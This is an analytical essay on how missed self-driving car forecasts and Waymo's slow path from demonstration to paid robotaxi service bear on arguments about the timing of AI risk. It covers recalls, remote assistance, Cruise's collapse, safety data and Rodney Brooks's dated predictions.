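# Self-driving car forecasts and what they teach about estimates of AI risk

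## What was promised for driverless cars, and the argument drawn from it

A driverless car, also called a self-driving or autonomous car, steers, brakes and navigates with nobody at the controls. Engineers had built experimental versions for decades before Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. From about 2013, carmakers, technology companies and government officials began to name the year in which the public would have such cars, mostly between 2017 and 2021. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in a number of cities, mostly in Waymo's cars, but they arrived later than promised and operate only in set areas.

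AI risk here means the chance that AI systems do very serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Some engineers in robotics and machine learning treat the slow progress of driverless cars as evidence about artificial intelligence in general. They have seen driving take ten years or more to go from an impressive demonstration to a dependable product, and they are still waiting for a capable household robot. They expect AI that could do serious harm to be slow to arrive for the same reason. The strength of their argument depends first on what people actually promised about cars and how sure they were.

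### Who promised what

Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, gave more dates for driverless cars than anyone. One of his best-known forecasts, made in a December 2015 interview, was that Teslas would drive themselves in two years. Fortune reported it in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015). He hedged it more than later quotations suggest. He used "autonomy" to mean that a car was less likely to crash than a human driver, and he allowed another year for regulators to approve it, or five or more in some places.

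Ten months later, on a press call, Musk added the goal of a coast-to-coast drive with no human help by the end of 2017. He said he felt "pretty good about this goal" (Business Insider India, *Elon Musk*, 2016) and that every car Tesla was then making already had the capability for full autonomy (Fortune, 2016). He repeated the date at the TED conference in April 2017 (Bronner, *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk’s ‘Boring’ TED Talk*, 2017). The drive did not happen that year. Musk said the code was not ready to go out to all Tesla cars, and he set a new date in the first half of 2018 (Business Insider India, *Elon Musk says Tesla will launch its cross-country road trip*).

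In April 2019, at an event for investors in Palo Alto, Elon Musk made his largest claim, that there would be a million robotaxis within about a year (CBS News, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*). Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes the claim in full. Owners would send their cars out to earn fares, and Tesla would take a cut. Tesla estimated a gross profit of $30,000 a year per car. Musk said of the source of some of these figures, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there" (The Truth About Cars, *Horses and Guinea Pigs*, 2019).

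Dennin also compiled Musk's earlier statements, in which the predicted date moved earlier and then later. In September 2013 Musk thought Tesla's cars could handle 90% of miles driven within three years. In 2014, according to Korosec, he said full autonomy was five or six years away, which meant 2019 or 2020. By December 2015 he had moved the date up to 2017. He then postponed it to 2019 in the TED conversation and to 2020 at the investor event. His 2014 estimate, the most cautious of these, gave about the same year as his last one, and both were wrong.

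Chris Urmson, who led Google's programme, set a more personal deadline in *How a driverless car sees the road*, a 2015 TED talk. He said that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was a statement of intent rather than a forecast, as he had just said that the timing was hard to give because the problem was so complicated.

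John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, published his dates for driverless cars in a September 2016 essay, reprinted as *Lyft Co-Founder*. In it he argued for his own business model, saying riders would prefer a clean, well-kept company fleet to Musk's mix of private cars. A later Lyft slide deck by Castor repeats the dates and adds a figure of a billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025.

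Anthony Foxx, the US Secretary of Transportation, had no car to sell but was also optimistic. At the Frankfurt motor show, he said he expected driverless cars to be in use all over the world within ten years, by 2025, according to Driverless Future's *US Secretary of Transportation*. By August 2016 he was more hopeful. BuzzFeed News' *Self-Driving Cars Will Go Mainstream In 5 Years, Transportation Secretary Says* quotes him as saying "it could be five years, it could be less". That autumn, in an interview with Warren (2016) for *The future of America is driverless*, he described an America in 2021 where families walk out of the house and call a driverless vehicle. An August 2021 blog post, *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021), says he declared that fully autonomous cars would be "everywhere" by that year, which is a stronger claim than he made in either 2016 interview.

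Ford made the boldest commitment among carmakers. Its August 2016 press release promised a high-volume driverless vehicle for ride services in 2021 (Electrek, 2016), with no steering wheel or pedals (ITS International, 2016). BMW set 2021 as its date for a fully autonomous car, and Nissan set 2020 for one that could drive itself on city streets (Fortune, 2017). In 2021, Gizmodo Australia found that Ford, Lyft and Tesla had all missed their promises, though it singled out one company for praise.

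That company was Honda. In June 2017 its chief executive said that Honda would bring automated driving to highways in 2020, including a function that would free the driver from watching the road in traffic jams (Honda, 2017). The Japanese government approved such a system in November 2020, and leasing began on 5 March 2021, about two months after the end of the target year. Honda produced only 100 of these cars, luxury saloons whose system takes over in congested traffic on expressways (Honda, 2021). Here too the press had exaggerated the original forecast. CiTTi Magazine understood it to mean that all Honda and Acura vehicles would have automated highway driving by 2020, and by that standard Honda's forecast was about as wrong as the others.

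In August 2026, Tesla's taxis in Austin appeared to have begun running without human supervision (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By late November, Texas had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxi without steering wheel or pedals, though riders had spotted fewer than half of them on the road (Hale 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). That is about 0.1% of the million that Musk promised for 2020, although Tesla's full taxi fleet is larger because it also includes ordinary Model Ys. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether Tesla's total includes supervised driving. The weekly gap was narrower, at about seven to one in Waymo's favour in October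 (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla says it may deliver the first Cybercabs to private buyers this year, but the buyers would be unable to use them (Dow 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*).

Of nine dated promises from these years, one came close:

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His son, aged 11, will not get a driving licence at 16 | About 2019 | Missed as a target: no driverless car could yet stand in for a licence | Urmson |
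| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed by over eight years, even if taxis in one city count | Korosec; Bonk |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless car for ride services | 2021 | Missed | Electrek; Gizmodo Australia |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless; private car ownership "all-but" over in major US cities | 2021; 2025 | Missed both | Zimmer; Gizmodo Australia |
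| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed; new date set for 2018 | Business Insider India; Business Insider India |
| Anthony Foxx, US government, November 2016 | Families across the country call driverless cars; his daughter, 16, has no licence | 2021 | Missed as a picture of the country | Warren |
| Elon Musk, April 2017 | An owner can sleep while the car drives | About 2019 | Missed | Bronner; Dow |
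| Honda, June 2017 | Automated driving on highways | 2020 | Near hit: on lease March 2021, 100 cars, traffic jams only | Honda (2017); Honda (2021) |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas in 2026 | Dennin; Hale |

### What counts as driverless

Scoring these claims takes a definition, and the speakers did not share one. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineers' standards body, and has six levels:

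- Level 0: the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car.
- Level 1: the car helps with steering or with speed, but not both together.
- Level 2: the car handles steering and speed together, while the human watches the road throughout.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the human must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the car drives itself with no human ready to take over, within a defined area and set of conditions.
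- Level 5: the car drives itself anywhere a person could.

Honda's traffic-jam system is Level 3, and today's driverless taxis are Level 4. Musk's "level 4" of 2015 can mislead anyone checking his record, because he was using an older government scale whose top level, four, meant the car was in charge for the entire trip. Ford called its planned Level 4 car "fully autonomous", although SAE reserves full automation for Level 5. CiTTi Magazine described a Level 4 car as one that might need its driver to take over in extreme weather, which is closer to Level 3.

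The gap between the levels that need a human and those that don't is wider than the numbering suggests. Urmson described a 2013 test in which Google lent its cars to 100 employees on condition that they pay attention. One of them, travelling at 65 miles per hour, turned round to get a laptop and then a charging cable out of a bag on the back seat. Drivers watched less as the car drove better, and Urmson concluded that improving driver assistance a little at a time would never produce a driverless car.

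He also estimated how reliable a driverless system would have to be to match human drivers. Human drivers in America make a mistake that causes an accident about once every 100,000 miles. A driverless system makes roughly ten decisions a second, or about 1,000 a mile, so it could make only one such mistake in about 100 million decisions. Musk made a similar point in 2017, telling the TED audience that a car that works 99.9% of the time is nowhere near good enough. If that means one crash in a thousand trips, a commuter who makes two trips a day would crash about every sixteen months.

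### Promises, forecasts and how to score them

None of the nine statements came with a probability. This matters because a forecast states what the speaker believes, while a promise to investors or customers is meant to get people to invest, buy the car or join the company. Musk spoke in 2019 to people deciding whether to hold Tesla shares, and in the same year he warned that buying any other car was "financially insane", as Gizmodo Australia recalled. He may have believed every date he gave, but his listeners couldn't tell whether he thought the chance was 95% or 30%.

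Numerical forecasts can be judged partly by their calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster gives a 30% chance, about 30% should occur. Checking calibration takes a long run of forecasts, and five are too few.

The Brier score works on any number of forecasts. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives 90% to a driverless taxi service opening in one city this year, 70% to a second city following, and 20% to the company selling a driverless car to the public. The first city opens and nothing else happens. The scores are:

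- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average is 0.18. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better than that. Nearly all of the error came from the second city.

If "very confident", Musk's phrase of 2019, means 90%, then his failed forecast of a million robotaxis gets a Brier score of 0.81, while a sceptic who gave it 10% would have scored 0.01 (lower is better). Averaging the scores for all four of Musk's entries would give too much weight to what is mostly a single mistake. Each failed mainly because the same software was not ready, so they are closer to one large error repeated than to four separate pieces of evidence about his judgment.

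The record can also be used as a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely or how slow a new case will be, but it is hard to choose the set. *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* groups driverless cars with fusion reactors, gene therapy, stem-cell treatments, the hydrogen economy, flying cars and artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do the full range of mental tasks that people can do; definitions vary). All of these are late, but they were put on the list because they are late. The same post mentions that the human genome project finished two years early, and leaves it off the list. The nine promises above have a similar flaw. One of the nine nearly came true, but that rate is a poor guide to technology promises in general, because people remember and collect the spectacular failures.

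### Experts whose dates keep moving

A survey that repeats the same questions is more useful than a collection of famous quotations. The consulting firm McKinsey runs one on autonomous driving. McKinsey sells advice to the industry it surveys, the respondents are leaders in that industry, and the published results end with tips for companies. These respondents probably lean towards optimism, which makes the direction in which their answers change more telling.

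McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports the third round of the survey, in which the experts' expected dates were one to two years later than in the 2023 survey. They expected robotaxis at large scale worldwide in 2030 instead of 2029, viable driverless trucks in 2032 instead of 2031, and city trials of privately owned Level 4 cars in 2032 instead of 2030.

The experts' forecasts slipped by a year or two, much less than Musk's, but the slip should be judged against the time between the surveys. If the surveys were two years apart, robotaxis at scale went from six years away to five, so the experts saw one year of progress in two years. Private Level 4 cars stayed seven years away, which means that by the experts' own estimates the industry had got no closer to them.

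McKinsey suggests that companies had underestimated the cost of getting from testing to commercial use, including the cost of handling the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to cause failures. The estimated cost of developing driverless trucks rose by 50 to 60%. The estimate for robotaxis rose only slightly, and McKinsey says this is because companies already running them know better what the job takes. Respondents ranked high costs as the biggest obstacle, with liability and regulation only in the middle. The share who expect the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher has fallen from 52% in 2023 to 39% now.

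McKinsey counts more than 700,000 fully autonomous taxi rides a week worldwide. That is about 36 million a year across all companies, less than 4% of the billion that Lyft expected for 2025.

### The argument from cars to AI

The engineers' case runs in four steps:

1. Informed people, with money and reputations at stake, missed their dates for driverless cars by years.
2. The cause was last-mile friction, the work, cost and delay between a convincing demonstration and dependable use at scale.
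3. An AI system that set out to do serious harm in the world, or that somebody used for it, would meet the same friction.
4. So an AI catastrophe in the near term deserves a lower probability than recent demonstrations would suggest.

The opening claim is true of the people in the table but much less true of informed people as a group. When Musk forecast two years in 2015, the consensus among established carmakers was 2025 to 2030, according to Leftlane News' *Musk*. Deadline Detroit reported that executives at a Frankfurt motor show in the same decade thought robot taxis were probably more than ten years off, while Carlos Ghosn, then head of Renault-Nissan, told reporters that all the problems would be solved by 2020. McKinsey wrote in 2017 that Level 4 cars would probably appear within five years, confined to particular areas, and that validating them might take years more. Gizmodo Australia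 rightly called this passage prescient. Some in the field hold that most specialists were never optimistic. The economist John Quiggin was optimistic, and in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* he admits that many commenters on his blog had told him he was premature. He had seen cars succeed in desert trials and thought that was most of the problem, when it was the easiest part.

If cautious forecasts were available all along, the lesson is partly about whom to listen to. The size of the misses is also a less reliable measure of friction in deployment, because the gap between a promised date and the real one includes an unknown amount of exaggeration by the speaker. The time from a first working demonstration to paid service would be a better measure.

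The claim that friction exists has better support, some of it from people whose forecasts were wrong. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," Musk told Korosec in the same interview in which he promised autonomy in two years. He was explaining why he had refused a bet with George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage and offered to have his system hold its lane from Los Angeles to San Diego. Musk suspected that Hotz could do it but thought it would prove nothing about roads everywhere. He added that two thousand lines of code would not cover the "8 billion corner cases of earth". He knew there was a long tail of rare cases but had no idea how long it was. Knowing that friction exists in AI does not by itself enable an engineer to say how many years it will add.

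*Where's My Self-Driving Car?* offers a helpful picture of why people underestimate the work that remains. In it, each ten-yard stretch of a football field is really twice as long as the one before. If the first stretch is ten yards, the last is 5,120 yards and the whole field is 10,230. A team on the ninety-yard line believes it is nine-tenths of the way there, but it is only about halfway. The picture explains how an honest engineer could be badly wrong, but nobody has measured that doubling, so it doesn't show that driving, or anything else, follows this pattern.

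Friction includes rare situations on the road, the cost of proving a car safe, the price of the hardware, and the law. The third step holds only if most of these also apply to an AI system doing harm. The driving record cannot show that they do, because every carmaker in the table was trying to build a car that almost never fails and wanted a regulator's permission to sell it.

How much the conclusion should change someone's estimate of AI risk also depends on their initial estimate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) gave 0.38%. These figures are dated, since the tournament closed before ChatGPT came out. Still, someone who halved the specialists'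 figure because of the record of self-driving forecasts would have an estimate of 1.5%, about four times the superforecasters' figure.

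## Waymo: from demonstration to paid service

The second step in the engineers' argument is that last-mile friction caused the delay. Waymo is the best case for testing this claim because it has gone from a research demonstration to a large paid service, and regulators have made it disclose a lot about what went wrong along the way.

### From the motorway to Phoenix

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, reported that his group's van had driven itself at about 60 miles per hour on an empty stretch of motorway. By 1995 the group's Mercedes saloon had travelled from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic. It drove itself for about 95% of the way, and a human had to step in about every nine kilometres.

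The next famous demonstration was the Urban Challenge, a race for robot cars that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in November 2007 on a disused air base in California. The cars had to merge, park and give way at junctions while other robots and human drivers used the same streets. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. Carnegie Mellon University's car won, averaging about 14 miles per hour. Chris Urmson, the team's technical leader, later joined Google's project.

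Google's early rides were convincing too. In 2012 it released a film of Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, sitting behind the wheel of a Prius as it drove him to a taco restaurant and a dry cleaner. Staff had programmed the route. In 2014 Google drove journalists around its home town of Mountain View with an employee ready to take over. In October 2015 Mahan rode alone on public roads in Austin in a small Google car with no steering wheel.

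Google's self-driving project became Waymo in 2016. In April 2017 it began carrying members of the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, with staff at the wheel. That November it announced that it was testing cars there with nobody in the driver's seat. It started charging fares in December 2018, but with staff behind the wheel again. It did not let the general public in its Phoenix area hail a car with no human driver until October 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge and 33 years after Dickmanns's report.

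Growth after that was slow, then very fast. Oh (2026) reports that Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 a week in March 2026. The company took more than three and a half years to reach the first figure and 22 months to go from there to the second. Anyone who extrapolated from its 2022 pace would have been far too pessimistic about 2026, the opposite of Musk's mistake.

### The service in late 2026

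Waymo opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 US cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, put the total at 15 by 30 October. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the fleet had reached about 4,000 cars in October.

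Waymo's service is less evenly spread than its number of cities suggests. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays a table that lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, together about two-thirds of the total. Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each.

Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Sacra (2026), a figure that had hardly changed since March. The true number is probably somewhat higher. Regulators' data for California, analysed by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show about 357,000 rides a week in that state in September. Dividing this by California's share of Waymo's miles or of its cars gives a national figure between about 530,000 and 650,000. Herger's guess of 4 million a month, or over 900,000 a week, looks much too high.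 It started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, but all of California, including Los Angeles, had only about 1.5 million in its record month.

Waymo still provides a small share of US ride-hailing trips. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American companies, reported close to 250 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 19 million a week, including some in Canada and Europe. Uber is roughly three times Lyft's size in the United States. Waymo's share is therefore probably a little under 1%, though it is much higher in San Francisco.

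Waymo is also falling behind its own forecasts. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, about double the latest published figure. In February it was in six metropolitan areas and planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year. By the end of October it had added about nine. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions a reported aim of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, about twice the number it had in October. These misses are small compared with those of the 2016 promises, but they come from the company that knows the most about running driverless taxis.

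### The arithmetic of rare failures

Long-tail situations are the usual technical explanation for the delay, and a little arithmetic shows why they take so long to deal with. Suppose a car fails at a constant rate, so that a failure is no more likely in one minute than in another, and let k be the mean time between failures. The chance of completing a trip of length t without a failure is exp(−t/k). Turned round, a car that is to succeed with probability p needs k = −t/ln(p). For a one-hour trip:

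- 90% success needs a k of about 9.5 hours.
- 99% success needs about 99.5 hours.
- 99.99% success needs about 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of non-stop driving.

If a car completes 99% of one-hour rides without a failure, someone who takes ten rides has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. An honest demonstration can therefore make the car seem finished to its passengers when its engineers still have to make failures a hundred times rarer to reach 99.99%.

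The formula also works with distance in place of time. Dickmanns's Mercedes averaged nine kilometres between interventions, so it had about a one-in-three chance of completing a ten-kilometre trip without one.

For Waymo, the answer depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Hubbard found 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one about every 204 miles. There were 6.0 collisions per million miles, or one about every 167,000 miles, and the regulator counts any contact, however minor, as a collision. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, a reasonable assumption for city traffic, then k is about 14 hours for a stop and about 11,000 hours for a collision. A one-hour trip would have a 93% chance of needing no help and a 99.99% chance of avoiding a collision. Waymo can run a good service at these rates because a car that is unsure can stop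 and ask a person.

### The people behind the cars

Remote assistance means that people at a distance advise or direct a driverless car when it is stuck or its software is uncertain. In Waymo's version, described in its *Advice, not control* (2026), the car's software sends a question, a person answers, and the software can accept or reject the advice. Staff don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only American operator to use overseas staff for this, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

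Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people, if each works 40 hours a week. That is still far cheaper than a driver in every car. At the California rate of stops, the four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in February would produce around 120 requests an hour, fewer than two for each agent on duty. But the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the need for help is growing with mileage. At February's ratio of agents to cars, the 20,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would need about 470 agents on duty.

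Waymo also has roadside staff and tow trucks that go out to the cars, and police and firefighters sometimes move a stranded car themselves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues that emergency services in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry. In a report on seven companies' remote operators, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) calls for stricter safeguards where a car has no human backup inside.

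### The San Francisco power cut

The formula above assumes that cars fail independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car first sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. With so many signals out at once, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, as Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

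City officials described the results in more detail at a hearing in March. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA (2026). That figure probably counts stoppages rather than separate cars, since Waymo had only a little over 1,200 cars in the area nine months later. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymos got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

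Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. That seems broadly right, although the line between software and operations is blurred when the software determines how often a car asks for help. Smith suggests that a car that sits in a live traffic lane waiting for advice, where a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3 of the SAE scale and not at Level 4. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, a problem a company could easily miss if it tested each car as though it were alone on the road.

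Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they hesitate less at dark junctions. It also says it has improved staffing for emergencies, but at the hearing it would not say how many people it had added.

### Off the freeways again

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, 38 years after Dickmanns's van had driven itself down a motorway. Freeways were the easiest roads for a demonstration because they have no pedestrians or junctions. They were among the last to get a service because a car that encounters a situation its software can't handle can't safely stop in the middle of a freeway until remote staff help.

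The freeway rides lasted about six months. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving there until it had improved how it handled planned closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing with the US road-safety regulator, gives two possible causes: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

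Waymo suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, the four areas that had them. The same week, it paused all service in Atlanta after an empty car stopped in flood water (Roy and Gomes, 2026, *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes*). It had already recalled about 3,800 cars that month over the risk of driving into flooded roads. Waymo's sixth recall covered 3,871 cars, after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones (The Next Web, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*).

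Roadworks and floods are uncommon on any one trip, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week meets them constantly. Because every car runs much the same software, seven of them can make the same mistake on the same day. A fix can spread just as fast. Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June and had it in every driverless car by 29 June. But Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides did not return until 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo had resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, so a few weeks of that gap look like caution.

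### Cities, permits and money

Waymo enters each city separately. It maps the streets, tests with trained drivers at the wheel, and then tests without them before admitting passengers. It planned to start the first two steps in Germany last summer, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) explains that the process takes months in some places, but much longer where the city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

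Arizona and San Diego help to separate the effect of the law from other causes of delay. Arizona welcomed driverless cars from early on and required little paperwork, but Waymo still took three and a half years to get from its first public passengers there in 2017 to an open driverless service in 2020. The law cannot explain much of that delay. In San Diego, by contrast, Waymo opened to riders about two weeks after California's regulator approved its expansion there in mid-August 2026, so the cars were evidently ready and the lack of a permit was holding up the launch.

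Waymo's employees were taking driverless rides in San Francisco by March 2022, but the state did not allow the company to charge the public for them around the clock until August 2023. The City & County of San Francisco had opposed this. Its presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) described growing interference with fire and medical crews, and argued that Cruise and Waymo should not have authority to expand as they pleased. The city's worry about blocked emergency vehicles looks well founded after the power cut, so the 17-month gap seems to have been more than red tape.

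Expansion is also expensive. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hong reported that the division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, although that division includes other businesses. Each additional car needs sensors, computers, depot space and charging, as well as passengers. Hubbard found that Waymo's miles in California rose 18% from the second quarter to the third while its rides fell 3%, and that 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. The freeway pause and preparation for new areas may explain some of this, but buying more cars will not by itself double the number of rides.

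### How Cruise ended

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. This was a long-tail failure, because pulling out of traffic after a crash is normally the safe thing to do.

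California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

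The accident alone probably did not end Cruise. Regulators have since let Waymo continue despite six recalls and the power cut. Cruise had lost its regulators' trust as well as its permits, and its owner did not want to pay for the years it would take to win them back.

### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo's main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers compared the cars' crash rates with human crash rates calculated from police and mileage data for the same areas. They adjusted the human rates for unreported crashes and for where in each city the Waymos drove.

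Crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent for Waymo. There were few such crashes, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, with a much narrower interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types in the study was significantly more common with Waymo.

It would take a great deal of bias to produce effects this large, but the study has limits. Most of its authors work for Waymo. It covers only surface streets, not the freeways where the cars later drove into roadworks. Its results depend on the staff who advise the cars and the managers who decide when to keep them off the road, as well as on the cars themselves. It also counts only crashes, so it would leave out a stalled Waymo blocking an ambulance. In October, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada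 trimestre* (2026) reported, from newer company figures, that the safety advantage was holding up as the fleet grew.

Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about one per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death (the distance m at which exp(−m/80 million) = 0.05). Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, nearly all with staff at the wheel. It now drives 50 million miles a quarter, so it covers 240 million in a little over a year. A company needs a big fleet to get this kind of proof, but the public would reasonably like to see it before the fleet expands.

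### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Other operators have had similar difficulties. Tesla relies on cameras, without the laser sensors and detailed city maps that Waymo uses, which should make expansion cheaper if it works. But so far Tesla has logged only 10 million autonomous miles in total, about what Waymo drives in two and a half weeks. Zoox, which Amazon owns, built a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with free rides, because federal rules kept it from charging.

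Chinese companies have come closest to Waymo. Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, when Waymo had not yet reached 500,000. Pony.ai had nearly 1,000 robotaxis that autumn and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. These firms work under different laws, with cheaper cars and supportive city governments, yet they built large services in the same few years as Waymo, not well before it. This suggests that American regulation was not the main cause of the delay.

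### How much of the delay was technical

Up to about 2017 the delay was almost entirely technical. A permit would not have helped a car that needed a human to take over every few miles, and Google had ample money. The next three years, in Phoenix, are harder to classify. Waymo had cars that could drive with nobody at the wheel, and it spent that time making failures rarer and satisfying itself that they were rare enough. Some of this was engineering and some was caution, but they are hard to tell apart from outside because a cautious company that doubts its car's safety does more engineering.

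From 2020 on, law and capital matter more. Permits delayed Waymo by up to 17 months in San Francisco, and Cruise's collapse removed a large competitor. Waymo's pace now depends in large part on money and the supply of cars. But the two big setbacks of the past year, the power cut and the roadworks, came from the cars' behaviour and Waymo's own procedures.

The second premise therefore holds fairly well. Developers spent most of the 13 years between the Urban Challenge and the open service in Phoenix turning a car that usually worked into one that almost always did. Permits and the other hurdles that people outside the industry tend to think of first caused far less of the delay. In San Diego, permits delayed the opening by at most the time Waymo spent waiting for one decision.

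## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and how he scores them

Rodney Brooks was among the roboticists who never believed the carmakers' forecasts. He ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, when most of the promised dates for driverless cars were still ahead, he published much later dates of his own. He has scored his predictions publicly every year since.

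Brooks's list lets us compare the optimists' broken promises with a well-informed sceptic's record over the same years. We can also use it to check whether judging cars well helped him to judge AI.

### The list and its rules

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review the list every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. It has 43 entries, and he used three labels for their dates:

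- NET, "no earlier than": the event will not happen before that year.
- BY: the event will happen by that year.
- NIML, "not in my lifetime": the event will not happen before 2050.

A few entries have both a NET and a BY, which together make a window. Of the 53 dates on the list, 36 are NETs, six are NIMLs and only ten are BYs (one has no label). The driving table has 18 entries but only one BY, a prediction that a big city will ban human drivers from part of its area by 2031.

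Brooks chose his dates mainly by asking how much of each technology already existed. If nobody had shown a technology working in a laboratory, he judged it very far off, and if only prototypes existed, still far off. He considered electric cars easy because manufacturers had been making most of the parts for a century.

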